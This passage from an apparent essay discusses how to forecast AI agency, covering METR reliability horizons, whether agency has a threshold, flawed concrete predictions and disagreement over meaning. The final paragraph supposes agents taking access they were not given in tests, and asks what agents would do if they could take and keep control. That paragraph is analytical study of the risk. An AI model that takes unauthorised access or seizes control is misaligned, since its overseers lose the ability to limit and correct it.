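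A forecast of behaviours still has to say how reliable the system will be. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by the middle of 2026. He was right by METR's 50% horizon but wrong at 80% reliability, where the best figure METR had reported by then was about four hours. This is the easiest question to deal with, since the forecaster only has to state a success rate.

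The hardest question to avoid is whether agency has a threshold. If agency grows gradually, small incidents should come before large ones, giving people time to learn from them. A long record of harmless behaviour is much less reassuring if something changes abruptly once a system has enough agency. Ngo expected the length of tasks AI could do to grow at a fairly steady rate. Kokotajlo expected that growth to accelerate once AI could do most tasks that take an expert about half an hour, because AI would then be automating much of AI research. He added that their forecasts wouldn't differ strongly until it was "pretty much too late". Until then, most behaviours either could name would fit both views.

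Forecasts that name a specific behaviour can also mislead. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, finds that most of the predictions she checked overestimated progress, though people who make bold short-term predictions tend to be those who expect a lot. She recommends defining such predictions concretely, but one of her cases shows that a concrete measure can be the wrong one. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marks this as false "in the relevant sense" and says that the number of lines isn't the relevant measure. A forecast about lines of code could have been correct and still misjudged how much programming AI could do.

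People can also agree on what will happen and disagree about what it means. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, observes in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI may expect it to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

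The same is true of power-seeking. A forecaster could predict that, by 2028, agents in a standard test will take access they weren't given in at least 5% of runs. Anyone could check this without deciding what agency is. But the prediction wouldn't cover what the same agents would do if they could take control and keep it, which nobody can safely test. To predict that, the forecaster would have to say what the agents want, how far into the future they care about it, and whether they would still pursue it when nobody could stop them.
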